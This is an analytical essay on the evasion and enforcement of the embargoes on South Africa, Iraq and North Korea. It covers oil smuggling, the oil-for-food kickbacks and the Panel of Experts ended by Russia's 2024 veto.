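Two Dutch anti-apartheid groups founded the Shipping Research Bureau in Amsterdam in 1980 to trace oil deliveries to South Africa, according to inlichtingendiensten.nl's *Shipping Research Bureau (SRB)*. Its researchers tracked tankers, identified those that had called at South African ports, and tried to work out which had delivered crude oil. They also questioned crews. In 1989 a researcher boarded a Norwegian ship in Amsterdam to interview the captain, who became flustered and ended the conversation. Lists in the officers' lobby showed that the company's ships had been sailing to South Africa for some time.

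The *Salem*'s sailing time was another clue. At a steady 13 knots, the ship should have covered the 8,500 miles from Kuwait to Senegal in 27 days. It took 38, which left ample time for a stop in Durban.

An early report by the Bureau, which Multinational Monitor (1981) summarised, covered the 150 tankers that called at South Africa from January 1979 to March 1980. The researchers concluded that 23 of them had most probably delivered crude. Shell owned or chartered more than half of the 23.

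The method could both count false deliveries and miss real ones. A tanker might call at Durban for some other reason, so a port call alone did not prove an oil delivery, which is presumably why the Bureau accepted only 23 ships. The method was probably much more likely to miss deliveries than to count false ones. The 23 ships had all sailed directly from the Gulf, while ships with a false name or destination were harder to trace. Lloyd's Register, for example, listed the *Salem* as bound for France. The arrival of the *Albahaa B* in Durban in March 1980 became news because the tanker exploded soon afterwards. Its owner then said there was "no mystery" about the ship, which had made a normal scheduled run for a South African company, according to Papers Past's *Tanker ‘broke S.A. oil ban’*.

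A rough calculation suggests that the Bureau's first count found about a fifth of South Africa's oil imports. If each of the 23 ships carried as much as the *Salem*, they delivered about 33 million barrels in total. Bailey put imports at 140 million barrels a year, or 175 million over fifteen months. That figure may be too high, but even if imports were a third lower, the Bureau would have missed most of the oil.

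Later investigations traced much of the oil to countries that officially took part in the embargo. The African National Congress (ANC), the main South African liberation movement, depended on some of those governments for support and preferred to accuse Western oil companies. Shipowners were easier to name than those governments, and Denmark and Norway passed laws against carrying oil to South Africa. From 1986, the Bureau supplied information to an official UN monitoring group.

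### Stockpiles and oil from coal

South Africa had prepared for an oil cutoff much as it had for the loss of its arms suppliers. The government required oil companies to hold thirteen weeks' supply of fuel, and it built up its own reserve, partly in disused coal mines. The CIA's *South Africa* (1985), an assessment of the country's vulnerability to sanctions, estimated that nonmilitary strategic stockpiles had cost $2 billion between 1960 and 1979, with oil accounting for 80 to 90 percent. By 1985 the reserve held more than 230 million barrels, enough to replace imports for over three years at normal consumption. The agency thought it would last at least six years with moderate fuel savings and one more plant to make oil from coal.

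Outsiders had thought South Africa much more vulnerable. In 1978 Bailey and a colleague estimated that it could survive an effective oil embargo for two years at most, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. For comparison, in July 2026 South Africa planned its biggest reserve build-up since apartheid, which would cover up to 81 days of consumption, according to Semafor's *South Africa plans major fuel stockpile to buffer against energy shocks* (2026).

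Sasol had made oil from coal since 1955, but its first plant met only about 3 percent of demand. A second opened in 1980 and a third in 1982, each able to produce about 45,000 barrels a day. By 1985 the three supplied some 40 percent of the country's liquid fuel. South African History Online gives the cost of the second plant as $3.2 billion. If it ran at full capacity for twenty years, construction would add almost $10 to the cost of each barrel, before interest, coal or wages. Motorists paid part of this through a levy on petrol. The new plants were a response to a steep rise in world oil prices as well as to the embargo.

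### The size of the tax

President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that South Africa had spent R22 billion more on oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have. This is the best-known estimate, but it should be treated with caution. Desai quotes it from a second-hand source, along with a newspaper version that gives the amount in dollars instead of rand, and neither quotation explains how officials calculated it.

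Botha's total looks too large to be a mark-up on oil alone. Spread over twelve years and 140 million barrels a year, it is about R13 a barrel. Iran sold oil to South Africa fairly freely until 1979, however, so most of the extra cost must have come later. If all of it fell in the last six years, the premium was at least R26 a barrel, when a rand was worth roughly a dollar. The full price Sasol paid for the oil it received from the *Salem* was only about $33 a barrel. Botha's total therefore probably includes the coal plants and the stockpile, unless he exaggerated.

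He also said that at times the country had only a week's oil left. That is hard to reconcile with the CIA's account that South Africa bought enough for its normal needs and filled a huge reserve, though he may have meant an earlier shortage.

Desai also quotes, at second hand, the economist Peter van Bergeijk, who estimated that the direct cost of the oil embargo in the 1980s about equaled South Africa's foreign debt, which was $15 to $20 billion by the end of the decade. This does not confirm Botha's number, since the two cover mostly different years.

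| Expense | Estimated cost | What South Africa got for it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil stockpile, 1960–1979 | $1.6–1.8 billion | a reserve that exceeded 230 million barrels by 1985 |
| Second Sasol plant | $3.2 billion | about 45,000 barrels a day |
| All extra spending on oil, 1973–1984 (Botha) | R22 billion, possibly including the items above | enough fuel for normal use |

The embargo never caused South Africa to run out of oil, but it made oil more expensive. Even if Botha's figure was twice the true cost, the country paid more than R900 million extra a year, much of it to traders in Rotterdam and Hamburg.

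Canada withdrew landing rights from South African aircraft, and none landed there afterwards. Van Bergeijk, writing for CEPR, a European network of economists, calls this probably the best-observed sanction of all time. But no South African aircraft had landed in Canada before the ban either, so it cost South Africa nothing, whereas the oil embargo cost it billions despite being partly evaded.

### The embargoes, the banks and the end of apartheid

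On 20 June 1985 the CIA told American policymakers that a widespread ban on new bank loans would have little immediate effect on South Africa. The country could cut imports and borrow from Swiss or West German banks if American banks stopped lending. But the CIA acknowledged in the same paper that this argument was weaker because short-term loans had grown from 38 percent of South Africa's foreign commercial debt in 1979 to 66 percent in 1984, and the country's reserves covered less than two months of imports. A serious crisis would require American lenders to leave just as confidence in the economy collapsed, which the CIA considered unlikely.

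The debt crisis came the same year. Foreign investors withdrew their money, new lending largely stopped, and capital inflows remained low until the early 1990s. *South Africans Prepare for Normal Oil Business* (Knott, 1993) reported that the oil industry expected governments to lift the oil embargoes once a transitional government took over. The arms embargo ended after Nelson Mandela became president in May 1994.

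Scholars disagree about how much these measures contributed to the end of apartheid. *Sanctions on South Africa*, a study of the mid-1980s economic sanctions, concludes that their role was probably very small and mainly psychological. It notes their limited economic impact and the years that passed before the government changed, and gives more weight to events in the communist bloc. Hennie van Vuuren argues that banks kept lending, tankers kept arriving and weapons remained plentiful, so the regime might have lasted another ten or twenty years. Reviewing his book *Apartheid Guns and Money* in The Round Table, one critic objects that van Vuuren's own evidence shows South Africa paid a large premium for oil, and counts that premium among the pressures that brought the regime down.

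Van Bergeijk argues that the debt crisis of 1985 would probably not have happened without the oil embargo. The size of the debt makes this plausible. The CIA's figures imply that South Africa owed foreign lenders about $23 billion at the end of 1984, close to Botha's estimate of the extra spending on oil. But the savings would have reduced the debt only if the government had used them to borrow less, and it might have spent them on something else. The oil embargo more likely left the country with less money in hand when its lenders lost confidence.

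Lenders also had less reason than oil traders to keep doing business with South Africa. A trader who supplied oil collected his premium soon after the tanker unloaded, but a bank that lent while others were leaving had to wait for repayment from a country that was running short of foreign currency. Each bank that left therefore gave the rest a stronger reason to follow.

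## UN sanctions on Iraq, 1990–2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, in Resolution 661, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and required every UN member to take part. It never imposed such a broad mandatory embargo on South Africa. The embargo on Iraq continued after the war that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991. In April 1991, in Resolution 687, the Council agreed to end the ban on Iraqi oil only after Iraq had satisfied UN inspectors that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. The sanctions stayed in force for almost thirteen years, until after American-led forces had overthrown Saddam Hussein.

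### A tight start

Iraq was unusually easy to cut off. Before the war, oil earned 95 percent of its foreign currency, according to *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*, an annex to an American-led team's 2004 report on Iraq's weapons. Iraq could export large amounts of crude only by pipeline across Turkey or Saudi Arabia, or by tanker through the Persian Gulf. Both pipelines closed within weeks, and a multinational naval force began stopping ships in the Gulf. At first, none of Iraq's neighbours openly refused to apply sanctions, as two of Rhodesia's had.

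In the year after July 1990, Iraq's oil production fell from 3.5 million barrels a day to about 350,000. Wartime bombing caused some of that fall, but Iraq had little reason to repair wells whose oil it could not sell. The Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, often called the Duelfer report, estimated that output per person dropped from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995.

### Jordan, Turkey and the Gulf

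Jordan had bought Iraqi oil under yearly trade agreements, known as protocols, since 1983. It kept buying after sanctions began and told the Security Council it was doing so. In May 1991 the sanctions committee, on which all fifteen Council members sat, "took note" of the trade, neither approving nor condemning it. Jordan was not cheating, since it hid nothing, but it had no exemption either.

Trucks carried about 58,000 barrels of crude and fuel a day to Jordan in 1990 and almost 100,000 by 2002. The 1990 volume was under 2 percent of Iraq's prewar production, yet the Iraq Survey Group judged that until late 1996 this trade was the key to the regime's financial survival. The trade was worth about $400 million a year to Iraq in the early 1990s, half of it in credit that Iraq did not repay during those years.

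Perhaps a thousand Turkish trucks a day carried fuel out of Iraq in spare tanks, and the Turkish government taxed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007). Smugglers in the Gulf kept close to the Iranian coast, where the naval force enforcing the sanctions could not follow, and then crossed to the United Arab Emirates. About half the proceeds went to Iraq, a quarter to the smugglers, and a quarter to Iran's Revolutionary Guard for letting them pass. The naval force caught only about 25 percent of the oil smuggled through the Gulf, according to a Pentagon estimate in *United Nations* (2006), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

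To evade the sanctions, Iraq had to sell oil at a large discount. Oil experts told GAO that Jordan paid about a third of the price of Iraq's legal exports and that other illicit buyers paid about two thirds. The discount corresponds to the premium that South Africa paid as an oil buyer under embargo.

### The oil-for-food exemption

In 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months to pay for food and medicine. Iraq refused, objecting that the amount was too small and the conditions violated its sovereignty. By the mid-1990s the average Iraqi was eating about 1,275 calories a day, when the UN standard was 2,100. In April 1995 the Council's Resolution 986 raised the offer to $2 billion. Iraq accepted in May 1996 and began exporting oil under the resolution that December.

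The oil-for-food exemption grew quickly. The Council raised the limit on oil sales to about $5.3 billion in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. The programme was meant for emergency food and medicine but eventually covered 24 sectors of the economy, including sport, culture and religious affairs. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme.

Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a New York account that the UN controlled, so in principle Saddam never had access to the money. From December 2000, 59 percent of it bought goods for the area under his control and 13 percent went to the Kurdish north. Another 25 percent compensated victims of the invasion of Kuwait, and the rest paid the UN's costs. Suppliers received their money only after inspectors confirmed that the goods had reached Iraq.

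But Iraq chose who bought its oil and who supplied its goods. The UN had considered having an independent agent make these choices, and then proposed stationing its own staff in Iraq's oil ministry. Iraq refused and, with Iraqis going hungry, the UN gave way. Iraq could now reward its friends and demand money from any company that wanted its business.

From the third six-month phase of the programme, Saddam's government used secret vouchers to allocate oil to people and parties it favoured. A recipient with no use for oil could sell the allocation to a trader for 10 to 35 cents a barrel. By volume, 30 percent of the allocations went to recipients from Russia, 15 percent to recipients from France and 10 percent to recipients from China, and all three countries had a veto in the Security Council. It is doubtful that the allocations bought any votes, since those governments already had commercial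 and political reasons to want the sanctions eased. The Iraq Survey Group had lists and officials' statements, but no direct evidence that the individuals and political groups on the lists had received the proceeds.

### How Iraq turned UN money into cash

Iraq began adding surcharges to its oil sales in September 2000. The surcharges depended on the UN approving a price slightly below the market price. Suppose a barrel was worth $20.00 and the sanctions committee had approved a price of $19.60. The buyer could secretly pay Iraq 25 cents and still save 15 cents, while the UN account received 40 cents less than the oil was worth. Saddam had wanted 50 cents a barrel, but his advisers warned that buyers would not pay it. Iraq started at 10 cents, and in January 2001 it raised the charge to 35 cents on oil for the United States and 25 cents on the rest. Some buyers paid in cash at Iraqi embassies,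 most often in Moscow.

Kickbacks on imports brought in much more. A supplier of goods worth $10 million would write a contract for $11 million and deposit $1 million with a bank in Jordan as a performance bond, which a buyer normally returns once the goods arrive. The UN account then paid the full $11 million, which covered the supplier's deposit, and the bank sent the $1 million to an Iraqi account, where Iraq could spend it freely.

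The UN's inquiry into the programme, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, found that 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil had paid surcharges, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Saddam's government, 2,253 had paid kickbacks or had deliberately delivered inferior goods and shared the savings. Many of the companies involved were from states that supported the sanctions. An Australian royal commission concluded that the wheat exporter AWB had made illegal payments through a Jordanian trucking company.

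### Syria, the return of flights and the attempted repairs

In January 2000, Saddam told his armed forces that the Security Council would never lift the embargo but that the embargo would "corrode by itself". *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the Duelfer report's chapter on Iraq's money, opens with that speech. Events that year supported his prediction. Iraq and Syria agreed a protocol in the spring, and late in the year oil began to flow through a pipeline that had been idle since 1982. Russian, French and Jordanian passenger planes landed in Baghdad that autumn, in open disregard of the American and British interpretation of the sanctions. In October, Jordan cancelled the agreement under which Lloyd's Register had inspected cargo for Iraq at the port of Aqaba.

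By March 2002 Syria was taking 180,000 to 250,000 barrels of Iraqi oil a day, Turkey 40,000 to 80,000 and Gulf smugglers 30,000 to 40,000. With Jordan's share, 350,000 to 470,000 barrels a day were leaving Iraq outside the Oil-for-Food programme, equal to 10 to 13 percent of prewar production. Legal exports under the programme, which was an exemption from the embargo, averaged about 1.25 million barrels a day over the surrounding six months. This was about three times the volume of the illicit trade, but the UN controlled the money from it.

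The United States and Britain had some success against the surcharges. The sanctions committee worked by consensus, so either country could delay approval of the price of Iraqi oil. From the autumn of 2001 they withheld approval until after the oil had been shipped, when everyone knew the market price. Buyers could no longer count on a margin from which to pay Iraq. Iraq cut the surcharge to 15 cents and sent its last invoice in September 2002.

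This retroactive pricing may also have hurt the humanitarian programme. The Congressional Research Service says it reduced oil sales by about 25 percent. Sales fell from 300 million barrels in the second half of 2001 to 226 million in the next six months. But Iraq stopped exporting throughout April 2002 in protest at Israel's incursion into the West Bank, so the new pricing probably caused only part of the fall.

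A broader attempt to repair the sanctions largely failed. In 2001 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, proposed "smart sanctions", which would let civilian goods in more freely and bring Iraq's trade with its neighbours under UN control. The neighbours objected that border controls would damage their economies, and the plan might have fared better with money to compensate them. In May 2002 the Council adopted only the looser import rules, which allowed Iraq to import anything not on a list of goods with possible military uses. Trade across Iraq's borders continued outside UN control.

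### Adding up the money

The two main inquiries published figures that are easy to confuse. The Iraq Survey Group put Iraq's illicit income from all sources at $10.9 billion. Volcker's inquiry put it at $12.8 billion, of which $10.99 billion came from trade outside the oil-for-food programme. Accounts that give $10.9 billion as the proceeds of smuggling alone have probably mixed up the two inquiries' figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports* correctly attributes $8 billion of the Survey Group's total to trade agreements with neighbours.

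| Source of income, in billions of dollars | Iraq Survey Group, 1991–1999 | Iraq Survey Group, 2000–2003 | Iraq Survey Group, total | Volcker's inquiry, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Syria | none | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Protocols with Turkey and Egypt | none | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Private buyers | not separated | not separated | about 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Kickbacks on imports | none | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
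| Surcharges on oil | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All sources | | | 10.9 | 12.8 |

The Survey Group's figure for private buyers is its total minus the other items. The private-buyer figure includes sales to Turkey before 2000, so the early truck trade does not appear under Turkey.

Jordan accounts for $1.6 billion of the $1.9 billion gap between the totals. The Iraq Survey Group had few Iraqi records of that trade and estimated much of it from debts and announced trade levels. Without Jordan, the totals are $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, which is close agreement for secret transactions. There is also a case for leaving Jordan out because the group's *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)* does not consider the Jordanian protocol illicit, since the UN knew of it, though it counts the protocol anyway.

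GAO compared these estimates with its own for roughly the years of the programme, 1997 to early 2003.

| Source of income, in billions of dollars | GAO | Iraq Survey Group | Volcker's inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade outside the programme | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Kickbacks on imports | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Surcharges on oil | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.2 |

The near match between the first and last totals is a coincidence. *Observations on the Oil for Food Program and Areas for Further Investigation* (Christoff, 2004) presented the $10.1 billion estimate to a Senate committee before the Survey Group published its findings from Iraqi records. GAO's auditors, who did not have those records, assumed kickbacks and a surcharge of 25 cents on every barrel from 1997, more than three years before Iraq began to charge a surcharge. Unlike Volcker's investigators, they also assumed steep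 discounts on smuggled oil. For surcharges and kickbacks, the two inquiries that used Iraqi records are more reliable.

Complete yearly figures are harder to find, but the Survey Group's method can be used to estimate kickbacks roughly. Its analysts divided $29 billion of delivered imports among the programme's phases in proportion to oil sales, then took 10 percent of each share. Applying this method to the published sales figures gives about $380 million in 2000, $700 million in 2001, $400 million in 2002 and $50 million in early 2003.

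Iraq earned most of the money late in the sanctions period. Excluding sales to private buyers, it earned about $6.7 billion from 2000 onwards, or some $2 billion a year, compared with about $400 million a year from Jordan in the early 1990s.

### Why the Council let known breaches stand

Slow detection explains little of the sanctions' erosion. Jordan announced its purchases of Iraqi oil, and the press reported the Syrian pipeline soon after it opened. The UN's oil overseers reported Iraq's surcharges on oil sales in December 2000, three months after the surcharges began, but the sanctions committee took another ten months to act.

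Each major power protected its own partners. The United States valued Jordan's part in the Middle East peace process, and Turkey was a NATO ally that hosted the American and British aircraft patrolling northern Iraq. Successive presidents signed yearly waivers so that American law would not penalise either country. France and Russia resisted action against Syria, and the United States also hesitated to press Syria because it wanted Syrian help against terrorism. After Syria joined the Security Council in 2002, it could block any inquiry into its own imports under the same consensus rule that had let the United States and Britain delay approval of oil prices.

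The Council also relied on Iraq's neighbours to keep weapons out and, in an unspoken bargain, tolerated their trade with Iraq in return. Syria traded but did not keep its side of the bargain. The Iraq Survey Group found it more willing than any other neighbour to let military goods through.

Officials in New York mostly looked for weapons rather than financial abuse. About 60 American staff checked contracts for goods with military uses, while the UN office that ran the programme recorded specific concerns about price or value in only about 70 of some 30,000 contracts. Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee found that the office also kept suppliers' complaints about kickbacks from the sanctions committee, and concluded that its director, Benon Sevan, had solicited oil allocations for a trading company. Sevan denied the allegations. The committee's report, *The Management of the United Nations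 Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), blamed the Council for leaving far too much initiative to Iraq and said that neither the Council nor the UN's leadership was clearly in command.

### Child deaths and the loss of support

In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported from a survey that deaths before the age of five in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. If the earlier decline in mortality had continued, about 500,000 fewer children would have died. In the Kurdish north, which was under the same embargo, the rate had fallen from 80 to 72. American and British officials took the contrast as proof that Saddam Hussein was to blame. But UN agencies ran the oil-for-food programme in the north, and the region was better off, so the comparison does not show how many of the deaths he caused.

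UNICEF was confident that nobody had tampered with the survey. But several large surveys after 2003 found no comparable rise in child mortality, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier results. Their case is strong because the later surveys covered the same years. The half million deaths probably did not occur, but figures for food intake show that the hardship was real.

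Whether people believed the number mattered more to the embargo's survival than whether it was accurate. Saddam wanted the world to see Iraqis as hostages of the UN, and his refusal of the 1991 offer had prolonged their hunger. Governments that wanted to trade with Iraq could now justify it by pointing to the suffering of Iraqi children. The United States made their case easier to argue by holding up contracts for trucks, electrical equipment and water treatment in case the Iraqi army used the goods. By May 2002 it had put almost $5 billion of goods on hold, though it said it approved 90 percent of contracts.

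Oil-for-food was meant to remove the objection that sanctions left Iraqis hungry, and it partly worked. Food intake reached about 2,200 calories per person a day by 2002. The programme also rescued the regime, whose economy had been close to collapse in 1995. Refusing any exemption would have kept the pressure on Saddam for a while, but it would have been hard to defend as Iraqis went hungry, and more states would probably have broken the embargo.

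### Did the embargo stop Iraq from rearming?

George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2004 that the sanctions had worked despite the leaks. They said UN inspectors had disarmed Iraq, and control of its oil money had kept it from rearming. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Troops found some chemical shells, but Iraq had made them before 1991.

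The sums support the argument. Iraq spent about $54.7 billion on weapons during its war with Iran in the 1980s, about $6 billion a year. Its illicit income under sanctions peaked at about a third of that annual figure, and much of it was credit that Iraq could spend only on goods bought in or through Jordan, Syria or Turkey. GAO also found that American and British scrutiny of contracts had limited Iraq's access to goods with military uses.

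The embargo was only partly responsible, though. Iraq destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, when the sanctions were less than eighteen months old, and UN inspectors destroyed more over the following years. The years from December 1998 to November 2002, when no weapons inspectors were in the country, are a better test of the embargo by itself. Iraq did not rebuild its stockpiles during that period, but it bought more and more military equipment. The budget of the agency that ran its arms industry rose from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003.

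Saddam may also have held back because he still hoped to end the sanctions. According to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, he still wanted such weapons, but after 1995 he put economic growth and the lifting of sanctions first. By 2000 he expected the embargo to fade whatever he did, and as it faded he had less to gain by holding back.

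## UN sanctions on North Korea since 2006

The Security Council tolerated violations of its Iraq sanctions that its own officials had reported. For North Korea, it set up a Panel of Experts to monitor the sanctions. For fourteen years, the Panel published evidence of violations and named the ships and companies involved. The sanctions remain in force, but Russia, a permanent member of the Council, ended the Panel's work in 2024, after the Panel had begun to report on Russia itself.

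### From an arms ban to caps on oil

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and within a week the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718. It banned trade in heavy weapons, goods for nuclear and missile programmes, and luxuries. Resolution 1874, which followed a second test in 2009, banned all North Korean arms exports and created the Panel of Experts.

For ten years the Council left most ordinary trade alone, but after more tests in 2016 and 2017 it targeted the whole economy. Resolution 2371 of August 2017 banned coal exports. Resolution 2375, a month later, prohibited transfers of cargo at sea to or from North Korean ships and restricted work permits for North Koreans. In December, Resolution 2397 capped North Korea's imports of crude oil at 4 million barrels a year and of refined products, such as petrol and diesel, at 500,000. It also gave states until 22 December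 2019 to send home any North Koreans earning money on their territory. Russia and China voted for all three resolutions.

The Security Council's cap on North Korea's refined oil imports is harder to police than a total ban would be, because someone has to add up the barrels, and the states that sell the oil can dispute the total. Under a ban, any tanker unloading refined oil there would prove a breach.

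### Tankers, barges and stolen cryptocurrency

Much of the illicit oil changed ships at sea. Foreign tankers met North Korean ones in the East China Sea, often at night and after switching off the transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020), its report on 2019, describes a tanker called the *Rui Hong 916* with the 9 in its name painted over. Another ship, the Chinese-flagged *Yun Hong 8*, collided with the tanker supplying it during a transfer, and that tanker's owners refused to let it come alongside again. The owners said their captain then provided paint to change the ship's name to *Yun Hong 18*, so that he could tell his managers it was a different vessel. He had already reported that an American patrol had circled his ship twice.

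In 2019 more foreign tankers sailed directly to the North Korean port of Nampo instead of using ship-to-ship transfers. One of them, the *Sen Lin 01*, called there at least fifteen times between January and July. Some ships evaded pursuers by entering another state's territorial waters, as smugglers of Iraqi oil had done off Iran.

One government told the UN Panel of Experts that North Korea exported 3.7 million tons of coal, worth about $370 million, between January and August 2019. North Korean ships transferred about 2.8 million tons of this to Chinese barges at sea. Other Chinese barges loaded at least 540,000 tons in North Korea and took it directly to ports in Hangzhou Bay, near Shanghai. Ships also took roundabout routes and carried false papers to make the coal appear to come from a port in a third country, much as Rhodesian chrome had been passed off as South African.

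The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimates that North Korea's income from illicit coal exports may have doubled, from $169 million in 2018 to at least $346 million in 2019. The UN Panel of Experts reported in 2021 that the shipments had largely stopped in late July 2020. North Korea had tightened its borders against COVID-19, and this quarantine did more to stop the coal exports than three years of UN enforcement.

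An embargo does not stop North Korea from stealing cryptocurrency, because theft requires no trading partner. North Korean hackers took about $3 billion in 58 suspected attacks over six years, according to the Panel's last report, as summarized in 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024). Thefts in 2023 may have brought in $750 million, about twice the coal income of 2019. The hackers still need someone to exchange the stolen coins for ordinary money.

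### Counting barrels against the cap

The United States estimated how much oil North Korea received, which nobody had measured directly. It used images to identify tankers that delivered there, then calculated how much they would have brought if they had arrived a third full, half full or 90 percent full. On these assumptions, North Korea had received almost three, more than four or almost eight times its yearly allowance by the end of October 2019. The highest estimate was 3.89 million barrels, according to *North Korea flouts sanctions through China shipping*.

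The range is wide, but even its lower end is far above the cap of 500,000 barrels. To stay within the cap, the tankers would have had to arrive about 12 percent full on average, which is implausible for ships that made repeated trips. China and Russia, which had to report their sales to the UN, declared about 409,000 barrels in total for the year.

The Asan Institute calculated that refined oil imports were 37 percent higher in 2019 than in 2018 and may have returned to their pre-sanctions level. If so, imports beyond the cap offset close to 100 percent of the intended cut in the cap's second year. NK News' *North Korea imported up to eight times its legal fuel limit* reports at least 121 shipments in nine months of 2020. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* gives a lower figure for a later period, probably in 2022.

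| Period | Estimated deliveries of refined oil | Multiple of the yearly cap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2019 | 1.4 to 3.9 million barrels | almost 3 to almost 8 | UN Panel of Experts |
| January–September 2020 | up to about 4 million barrels | up to 8 | NK News |
| Eight months, probably of 2022 | nearly 800,000 barrels | 1.6 | Global Trade Review |
| January–September 2023 | 1 to 1.5 million barrels | 2 to 3 | 38 North |

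No row covers a full year, so the table understates the annual totals. I found no volume for 2021, but 38 North counts 2023 as the sixth year in a row in which North Korea probably broke the cap. The drop after 2020 is weak evidence of better enforcement, since the pandemic had reduced trade of every kind and the estimates may be based on different assumptions.

### How the Panel worked, and who objected

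The Panel had eight members, including one from each permanent member of the Council. They studied images from governments and commercial satellites, searched shipping databases, and wrote to shipowners, brokers and flag registries. Private researchers had once traced tankers to South Africa in a similar way, but the Panel's letters carried UN authority. When the Panel asked about the *Rui Hong 916*, a previous owner handed over the sale documents. These led through a Japanese company to a Chinese shipyard and an "end buyer" identified only as a Mr. Wang.

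The Panel also reported quickly. Its report on 2019 reached the Council's sanctions committee on 7 February 2020 and was published on 2 March, four months after the last delivery in the American count. By comparison, the public waited nearly twelve years to learn about Shell and BP in Rhodesia.

Violations were detected quickly but led to little punishment. In June 2019 the United States, supported by 25 other states, told the committee that North Korea had exceeded its yearly cap in the first four months and asked it to halt all further deliveries. Russia called a decision premature, and China wanted more evidence. In 2020, 43 states reported that North Korea had far exceeded that year's cap by the end of May. In 2023, 55 states called for action, and Russia and China blocked it again.

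The dispute appears even in the footnotes of the Panel's 2020 report, where "a couple of experts", unnamed, thought the coal figures needed more corroboration. These or other experts also rejected the Panel's method of converting tons of refined oil into barrels, on which the committee had never agreed. Declared sales for 2019 came to about 409,000 barrels at the Panel's rate and 429,000 at the usual industry rate. The difference could not have affected a finding that North Korea had imported several times its limit, but the official total remained unsettled while the committee had no agreed rate.

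### The veto of March 2024

The Panel was vulnerable because its mandate ran for only a year at a time, and renewing it each spring took a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The sanctions have no end date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which can also be vetoed. Russia could therefore end the Panel with one veto, but it could not lift the sanctions without American, British and French consent.

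In 2024 Russia tried to change the first of these rules by proposing that the sanctions lapse unless the Council renewed them each year, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Any permanent member could then have ended the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. China's proposals were milder. It wanted the Panel to drop its midterm report and to get the committee's approval before sending a report to the Council, which would have allowed a single objection to hold up the report.

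As concessions, the United States, which drafted the resolution, made the midterm report confidential in the final text and added that the Council was ready to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025. It did not include the expiry date that Russia wanted. On 28 March, after a six-day postponement, thirteen members voted for the text, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The Panel ceased to exist on 30 April.

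Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions had not achieved their aims or encouraged dialogue, and that they placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He dismissed the Panel's work as headlines and poor-quality photographs. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the American representative's simpler explanation for the veto, that the Panel had begun the previous year to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia was by then buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, although the sanctions it had voted for banned such purchases.

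These accusations came from governments that supported Ukraine, and Russia called them unfounded insinuations. Russia's complaints about the sanctions also had some basis. The UN Panel of Experts had accepted in 2020 that the sanctions probably did unintended harm to civilians, though it could not say how much, and North Korea had not disarmed. But Russia already knew this in earlier years, when it let the Panel continue, and it turned down a text that promised the review it said it wanted. The arms trade explains the timing of its decision to end the Panel far better than these complaints do.

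China's behaviour suggests that exposure alone was not enough to make a state remove the monitoring Panel. The Panel described Chinese barges and ports for years, and China responded by questioning the evidence and trying to delay the reports. Russia had more at stake in 2024 because it needed ammunition. It was already under heavy Western sanctions, so it had less to lose from Western disapproval.

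With its veto, Russia openly defected from the monitoring but not from the sanctions themselves. The United States had done the reverse over Rhodesia, when it legalised chrome imports but left the UN's committee in place to criticise it. Russia still denied buying weapons, so by the definitions used here it was defecting from the monitoring in order to go on cheating on the sanctions.

### Eleven states take over

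Within weeks Washington was looking for a substitute, according to *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024). In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

Each report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team covers one subject. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, that October, covered cybercrime and North Korean IT workers abroad, who can earn up to $10,000 a month. The latest, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), was published on 16 September.

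The report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, almost seven years after the deadline for sending them home. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of them. It sent back 10,000 to 20,000 between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. Russia had 15,000 to 30,000 at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones. It disguises such workers by issuing them student visas, so it evidently still wants to hide the breach.

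The team puts North Korea's income from this labour at $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The state takes 80 to 90 percent of the workers' wages. The total looks high beside the report's other figures. At an average of $7,500 a year, the workers in Russia would earn $113 million to $225 million. Most of the rest would have to come from China, where wages can be as little as a fifth of those in Russia. The total makes sense only if a fairly small number of highly paid IT workers bring in much of the money.

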